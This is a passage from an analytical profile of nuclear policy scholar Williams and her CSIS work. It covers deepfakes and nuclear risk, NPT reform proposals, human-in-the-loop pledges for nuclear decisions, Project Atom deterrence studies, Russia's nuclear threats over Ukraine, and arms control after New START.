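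Technologies that distort information ranked highest for both impact and likelihood of development. They include deepfakes (convincing fabricated recordings or images) and systems that jam satellite signals or replace them with false ones. Favaro and Williams pointed out that these tools are neither complex nor hard to use. A deepfake could embarrass an official or, worse, contaminate a state's classified data and make its leaders distrust their own intelligence services.

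The scores reflect the opinions of 61 experts in 2021 about crises that have not happened. A different panel, or a crisis between India and Pakistan, might have produced a different ranking. But the finding complicates Williams's hopes for AI, because software that searches intelligence for patterns would depend on data that an adversary might falsify. Better analysis could expose some forgeries, but it could also make others seem more credible.

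Favaro and Williams suggested to ministers that Britain build its own system for tracking objects in orbit, perhaps with one radar in the Falklands and another in northern Scotland. They suggested running it as a civilian programme because civilian data is easier to share. They also wanted the P5 to agree on measures to avoid misunderstandings, citing the 1972 agreement to prevent incidents at sea as a model.

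The two authors examined the war in Ukraine in "False Sense of Supremacy", a 2023 article for the *Journal for Peace and Nuclear Disarmament*. Williams (2024), in *The nuclear order and emerging technologies*, draws on it to argue that drones, hypersonic weapons and other advanced arms may have made Russia overconfident and encouraged it to invade in February 2022. When the weapons failed to bring a quick victory, Russia fell back on nuclear threats. She expected it to rely on nuclear weapons even more as its conventional forces wore down.

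The danger here comes from leaders' beliefs about a technology, which may have little to do with what it can do. This account is plausible, and the authors are right to say "may", since outsiders know little about what convinced the Kremlin that it would win. A low opinion of Ukraine's army could have produced the same confidence. Williams herself says that Russia's nuclear threats began at the start of the war, so disappointment with its new weapons cannot explain all of them.

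### Bringing technology into the NPT

Williams wrote two reports, in August 2020 and February 2024, on how the NPT should deal with emerging technologies. In both, she warns that the treaty could become irrelevant if it does not address them. The first is more hopeful and focuses on possible benefits, such as those of blockchain, a form of digital record that is very hard to alter unnoticed. Finland had just demonstrated a prototype that used it to track nuclear material. Williams wanted the P5 to discuss emerging technologies with outside experts and report back to the other members. She also wanted the non-nuclear states to set up a commission of officials, academics and people from industry.

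The 2022 review conference gave her little encouragement. Its draft final document used the word "technology" 27 times, but only one of those passages dealt with how new technologies might affect nuclear risk or disarmament, and Russia blocked the document. The 2024 report therefore discusses politics much more. Williams concedes that the treaty's agenda is already full, and that a new subject could distract from disarmament or worsen disagreements among members.

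She identifies four ways in which technology strains the treaty:

- A state that falls behind in conventional technology may rely more on its nuclear weapons, as she thinks Russia has.
- Technologies that threaten a state's nuclear forces encourage it to build better ones, which leads to an arms race in quality.
- Techniques such as 3D printing could make it easier for new countries to acquire nuclear weapons, though this has not happened yet.
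- Most of the new technologies have escaped arms control, partly because inspectors can count missiles but cannot count software.

She makes four recommendations. She admits that the first, a joint statement that the problem exists, may look largely symbolic. The second is a science and technology working group within the NPT, led by one nuclear-weapon state and one non-nuclear-weapon state, such as Britain and Mexico. She also recommends that existing forums, including CEND, take up the subject and that the P5 begin discussing it immediately.

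The working group is the most promising of these, because Britain and Norway have already cooperated in a similar way on verifying disarmament. It could do much less about the first two strains, because states build better nuclear forces out of fear of their rivals, and a technical committee will not change that. Four of the nine nuclear-armed states are also outside the treaty.

### A human in the loop

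Williams suggested that the P5 jointly commit to keeping a human in the loop in nuclear decisions. In 2021, she and Favaro had urged NATO members to make the same pledge "as a matter of priority". Williams wrote in February 2024 that four of the P5 had already done so, alone or together, but did not name them. Russia is presumably the exception, since she has described it as historically reluctant. That would make China one of the four, although its best-known statement came nine months later.

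In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the CSIS debate, Scharre called China's agreement "a huge diplomatic win". A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* said, "I wouldn't call it an agreement," but counted it as a success that both governments put the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) proposed extending the pledge to all nuclear-armed states, including those outside the P5. In War on the Rocks in 2026, Scharre and Depp still saw only modest progress.

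It isn't clear how much such a pledge would forbid. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, that watched for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it found them and could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a junior official in a bunker. A government with such a system could truthfully say that it kept a human in the loop, even though most people would think the pledge was meant to prevent systems like this.

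Some governments may also see an advantage in giving up human control. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of parliament and two samples of the public to imagine a Russian invasion of Estonia, and varied the threat that Russia made to keep NATO out. They found some inconsistent evidence that people took a nuclear threat more seriously when a machine would carry it out. They do not recommend such systems. But if the effect is real, it gives states that rely on nuclear threats a reason to refuse the pledge, including Russia, whose signature would matter most.

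A pledge to keep a human in the loop would not remove all the risk, even if everyone honored it. NTI (2025), a Nuclear Threat Initiative study based on interviews with 32 experts, raised the concern that a human in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient, because AI can corrupt the information that person relies on. Favaro and Williams had made much the same point about deepfakes four years earlier, but they did not apply it to the pledge they were recommending.

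In the 2025 debate, Mineiro said that responsibility would always lie with the person who gave the order. Williams asked whether it would always be possible to trace who was ultimately responsible if AI had contributed to the decision and something went wrong. "No," Mineiro answered. "You would not." Cox and Williams had wanted a human in the loop so that someone would be accountable.

She closed the event by suggesting the pledge as a topic for possible arms control talks between Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin. She has also written about AI as a competitor for nuclear material. *Pitting Nuclear Modernization Against Powering AI* examines the Trump administration's plans for the American plutonium stockpile.

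## What has she done as director of the Project on Nuclear Issues?

PONI, which CSIS founded in 2003, does research and trains people early in their careers. It holds conferences and public debates, including the one on AI in NC3 that Williams moderated, and publishes work by its own staff and by outsiders. CSIS also publishes papers by participants in PONI's Nuclear Scholars Initiative, a scheme for younger specialists. A collection that the website The Republic of Agora (2025) reposted includes papers on subjects as varied as North Korea's command arrangements, Saudi Arabia's options and Britain's part in reassuring the Baltic states.

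PONI also runs a regular dialogue among American, British and French specialists, which began before Williams became director. Rebecca Hersman, an earlier director and the lead author of *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, wrote about the dialogue in HuffPost during Donald Trump's first term. As of 2026, CSIS lists five PONI staff members, including Williams, and six outside advisers, several of them former Pentagon officials.

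When CSIS announced her appointment on 16 May 2022, Williams said that the PONI community had been important to her career. The job took her back to Washington, about seven years later than she had planned. On the podcast Smart Women, Smart Power, she talked to Kathleen McInnis about leaving academia, a move McInnis had also made.

Besides her UN and State Department advisory posts, she has worked with the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on science and technology. The board's 2023 biography lists her as a permanent subcommittee member.

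### Two rivals at once

During the Cold War, the United States had one nuclear rival of its own size. Project Atom 2023 examined how the United States could deter two such rivals, Russia and China, through 2035 and, if necessary, defeat them together or one after the other. PONI invited experts who disagreed to write competing strategies. CSIS had devised this approach about ten years earlier, and PONI revived it under Williams. Williams and colleagues acknowledge support from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon.

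Williams co-wrote the opening chapter of *Project Atom 2023* (Williams, Hartigan and MacKenzie, 2023). It starts from the war in Ukraine, which they thought had shown that Putin would use nuclear threats to pursue regional ambitions. The five strategies that follow are by invited authors, including Franklin Miller, now a PONI adviser, and Jon Wolfsthal of CNAS.

In the same volume, Oriana Skylar Mastro, a China specialist at Stanford, doubted that the United States needed to change much to deter China. She thought China's build-up was consistent with its policy since its first nuclear test in 1964 of keeping just enough weapons to survive an attack and retaliate. American missile defences and new conventional weapons had made that harder, so China needed a larger force to follow the same policy. Even 1,000 Chinese warheads, then a worst-case projection, would be less than a quarter of the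 American total of 5,244.

Mastro also warned against using nuclear weapons to deter a conventional Chinese attack, because China might copy the idea and respond to American conventional operations with nuclear threats. Two years later, Williams recommended a similar form of deterrence.

In between, CSIS published *Project Atom 2024*, which addresses how to influence an enemy's choices after a war has started. Grauer had found this subject missing from Williams's work on hypersonic gliders.

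### Russia's threats over Ukraine

In *Deter and Divide* (2023), Williams, Hartigan and colleagues compiled a data set of Russian nuclear threats, exercises and announcements from the first 18 months of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, along with Western responses. The wider study covered nearly 450 public statements and other items, according to *The Long Shadow*, a February 2024 follow-up from CSIS.

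They asked what Russia hoped to gain from its threats, whether Western efforts to prevent nuclear use had worked, and whether Putin might use a nuclear weapon if he were losing. They divided the period into three phases.

From February to July 2022, Russia used its threats mainly to warn NATO not to join the war. Three days after the invasion began, Putin put his nuclear forces on "high combat alert". American officials said they did not fully understand the order and saw no change in how Russia's forces were deployed.

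The second phase, from August to October, was the most dangerous. Ukraine's army was advancing in the Kharkiv and Kherson regions, and Russian officials hinted that they might use nuclear weapons to defend the land they had annexed. In late October they began claiming that Ukraine was about to set off a "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material. Western experts feared that Russia was preparing an excuse to use a nuclear weapon itself. The United States and its allies warned Russia publicly and privately of severe consequences. India, followed by China, publicly opposed nuclear use for the first time in the war.

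Russian officials sounded more conciliatory in November. In the third phase, which ran to July 2023, they resumed their threats with less urgency and made the risk seem greater in other ways. Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START and announced that he would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus.

Williams and her co-authors concluded that the threats might have kept NATO out of the war and slowed military aid, but had not stopped the aid from growing. The threats were most intense when Russian forces faced collapse, so the danger could return if that happened again. Pressure from the West, India and China seemed to have helped calm Moscow. Williams and her co-authors advised Western leaders to make clear that they would respond to nuclear use, without specifying how. They also wanted the United States to work with India and China and to rebut Russian claims that played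 down the threats.

There is fairly good evidence that Russia's threats followed its fortunes on the battlefield. The evidence that outside pressure worked is weaker, because the study has only one clear case of Russia backing down, and several things changed at about the same time. Russia also withdrew from the city of Kherson that November, which gave it a shorter line to defend and made a rout less likely. The authors acknowledged that they did not know how much the foreign warnings had affected Putin, and their first recommendation was that the US government try to find out.

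It is just as hard to tell what the Russian threats achieved, because NATO governments had reason to avoid fighting a country with the world's largest nuclear arsenal whether or not Putin made threats.

### A war with China

Project Atom 2025, which PONI launched on 10 December 2025, examined how the United States could manage escalation in a conflict with China. Five invited authors each wrote a strategy covering the stakes, the risks of escalation, and the military and diplomatic tools available. They looked five years ahead and could choose their own scenarios, but had to assume that New START had expired without a replacement and that China still refused to discuss arms control.

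Williams wrote the introduction and conclusion of *Project Atom 2025* with Lachlan MacKenzie and Elena Tiedens. They described three ways a war could escalate, which were going from conventional to nuclear weapons, spreading to other countries, and dragging on. They thought analysts had neglected the last of these, and that time would favour China unless American defence policy changed.

Their argument rests largely on industrial capacity. In CSIS war games over Taiwan, the United States was likely to run out of some long-range precision missiles in less than a week, and the most advanced ones take about two years to build. China's enormous shipyards could also repair and replace ships much faster than America's. Many of the conventional weapons most useful for defending Taiwan are also in demand in Europe.

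The three authors therefore concluded that the United States would have to rely more on nuclear deterrence, at least in the short term. They favoured more regional-range nuclear weapons, because China might not believe that Washington would use its long-range strategic weapons in a conventional war far from home. They also wanted investment in the defence industry, a campaign to persuade the American public that Taiwan matters, and continued attempts to talk to Beijing. They were inconsistent about how firmly they held the nuclear recommendation, writing in some passages that the United States "may" need to rely more on nuclear weapons and in others that it "will".

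The invited authors agreed about most of the stakes but disagreed about this. Kori Schake, Matthew Costlow and Mike Albertson all wanted a stronger nuclear force in the region, and Schake also suggested sharing nuclear responsibilities with allies there. Rebecca Shrimpton thought long-range conventional weapons, missile defences and the existing American nuclear forces were all essential.

Adam Mount dissented, arguing that greater reliance on nuclear weapons would make crises less stable, set off a costly arms race, worry allies and make American threats less credible, and would not help much in an actual war. He wanted each government to state its limits on nuclear use publicly before any war, so that the other could monitor whether it kept to them. Williams and her co-authors did not rule this out, but doubted that transparency would deter China and thought Washington might need to stay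 ambiguous.

They make a good case that the United States is short of conventional weapons, but it is less clear that nuclear weapons would make up for the shortage. If China cares more about Taiwan than the United States does, which they say is a common perception, it might doubt an American threat to use even a small nuclear weapon. New nuclear weapons also take years to build, so they are an odd remedy for a short-term problem, although the United States could move some existing ones closer to China. Because the contributors had to assume that arms control was unavailable, the project could not test whether an agreement would reduce the need for more weapons.

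The volume recommends greater reliance on nuclear weapons, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge financial support for it from Northrop Grumman, which builds the B-21 nuclear bomber. This does not show that the money influenced the conclusions, and Mount's dissent appears in full.

### Arms control as part of the competition

Williams has kept writing about arms control alongside this work on deterrence. She worked on a CSIS report, *Integrated Arms Control in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2022), before she joined the centre. Its title fits the position she has taken since, that governments should plan arms control and deterrence together. She sees an arms control agreement as a bargain between rivals who go on competing but accept limits in one area.

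In a 2023 article for *Foreign Affairs*, she and Ulrich Kühn, a German arms control scholar, proposed arms control based on behaviour. Behavioural agreements limit what a state does with its weapons, whereas traditional treaties such as New START limit the weapons it may own. Examples include the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, which limited what American and Soviet warships could do, and a pledge to keep a human in the loop.

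Rules of this kind are useful for technologies that inspectors cannot count. They are also simpler than the exchanges of unlike weapons that Williams proposed in 2019, because states with very different arsenals can accept the same rule. Their weakness is that a government can abandon a promise about its behaviour within hours, while rebuilding dismantled missiles takes longer. It is most likely to abandon the promise in the kind of crisis for which it was made.

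### After New START

Three days before New START expired, Williams published *Three Truths About the End of New START* (2026). She argued that the treaty's end need not start an arms race or lead to a massive American build-up, and that it might open "a new era of arms control". She also called for "diversifying and expanding the U.S. nuclear arsenal".

She compared how Russian, Chinese and American forces had changed since 2010. Russia's nuclear-capable systems had grown by 22 per cent on average. China had 88 per cent more intercontinental missiles and 635 per cent more intermediate-range ones. The United States had cut its intercontinental missiles by 11 per cent and its submarine-launched ones by 17 per cent. She wrote that if this was an arms race, the United States was losing it.

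These figures show that American restraint did not stop the others from building. But percentages exaggerate the contrast with China, which started from a small force. The United States also made some of its cuts to comply with New START, so not all of them show voluntary restraint.

Williams described four ways in which the United States could change its plans:

- It could put more warheads on its existing missiles, which might roughly double the number deployed.
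- It could buy more weapons for use within a region, as Costlow had recommended in Project Atom 2025.
- It could expand its current modernisation programme, for instance with more B-21 bombers or Columbia-class submarines.
- It could leave its nuclear plans alone and invest in conventional forces.

She did not choose among the first three, but thought the fourth carried a significant risk that allies would lose confidence in American protection and build their own nuclear weapons. Williams wanted a more varied force and probably a larger one, though not radically larger. This went beyond the existing modernisation programme, which Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START, had described as replacing old systems that were no longer safe to operate.

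Her critics think that such a build-up would make agreement harder. Williams quotes Senator Ed Markey's warning that if the United States put more warheads on its missiles, Russia would do the same and China would use it as an excuse to expand further. In *New START on the Brink*, an Arms Control Association article, Liang and Kimball (2026) expected "a new era of unconstrained global nuclear competition". They credited decades of treaties, supported by both American parties, with the dramatic reductions since the Cold War.

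RAND's *New START’s Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) falls somewhere between them. It agrees with Williams that the treaty's end would not set off an immediate arms race, but predicts a more dangerous world because the two sides lose the habits of inspection and dialogue that helped them manage their competition. Williams also values that transparency, and noted that Putin's offer to observe the treaty's limits for another year did not include a return to inspections.

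Her own definition of an arms race poses a problem for her. She describes it as a cycle in which one side builds up in direct response to the other, usually automatically. By her account, the United States has not responded so far. If it now expands its arsenal because Russia and China have expanded theirs, it will complete the cycle. She could reply that a limited and deliberate increase is not automatic. That would be true of the American decision, but Russia and China would decide for themselves how to respond.

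The best argument for combining a build-up with negotiations is that it gives the other side something to bargain for. In 1979 NATO decided to deploy new missiles in Europe while offering talks, and eight years later the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, which banned that whole class of missile. Williams's argument in her 2016 article on Russia, that Moscow needed treaties because it could not afford an arms race, also supports this approach. The RAND commentary considers a similar strategy for Europe, in which a conventional build-up, and perhaps later a nuclear one, would put pressure on Russia. According to the commentary, this would be difficult and would depend on the war in Ukraine exhausting Russia.

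China is a harder case. If Mastro is right that China is building more nuclear weapons because it fears losing its ability to retaliate, a larger American force will increase that fear and probably lead China to build more missiles. If China wants the weapons to intimidate its neighbours and keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan, American restraint will not achieve much either. Williams leans towards the second view because China expanded its arsenal while American nuclear forces shrank or stayed the same. But American missile defences were improving during those years, so the record also fits Mastro's explanation.

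### Talks with Moscow and Beijing

*Three Truths* also proposed that Trump lead a diplomatic effort himself and meet Putin and Xi Jinping. The three could commit to hotlines, to keeping a human in the loop and to the NPT. China avoids anything that sounds like arms control, but Williams thought a leaders' meeting might tempt Xi. She also wanted other countries to criticise Russia and China for their build-ups and nuclear threats, and complained that some governments that champion disarmament had stayed silent. South Africa, for example, had abstained on four UN resolutions about Ukraine. Finally, she called for training to preserve the practical knowledge of people who had negotiated and carried out treaties like New START.

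She sees civil nuclear exports as part of the same competition. In *Nuclear Statecraft* (September 2026), she and her CSIS colleague Jane Nakano examined a proposed nuclear energy agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia. They found both risks and opportunities for American security, and considered how the deal might affect non-proliferation norms and Washington's rivalry with China.

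By November, the Trump administration wanted "denuclearization" on the agenda for possible talks with Putin and Xi at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. In *Trilateral "Denuclearization"* (2026), a commentary of 9 November, Williams set out more modest aims. She urged Washington to use the talks to prepare for three-way arms control and promote transparency, and to "out-compete Beijing and Moscow in nuclear diplomacy". In *Trump seeks nuclear cuts at summit with Putin and Xi*, Höller (2026) reported that the American push to discuss reductions had surprised many observers and that the chances of success were low.

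The three leaders met on 19 November, so Williams was right that Xi might accept a meeting at that level. They issued a joint "Declaration toward Peace", which Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, dismissed as nearly worthless. On nuclear weapons, it repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement against nuclear war, which the P5 leaders had already reaffirmed in 2022. Croucher wrote that the other commitments concerned UN reform, fuel supplies and keeping international courts at a distance.
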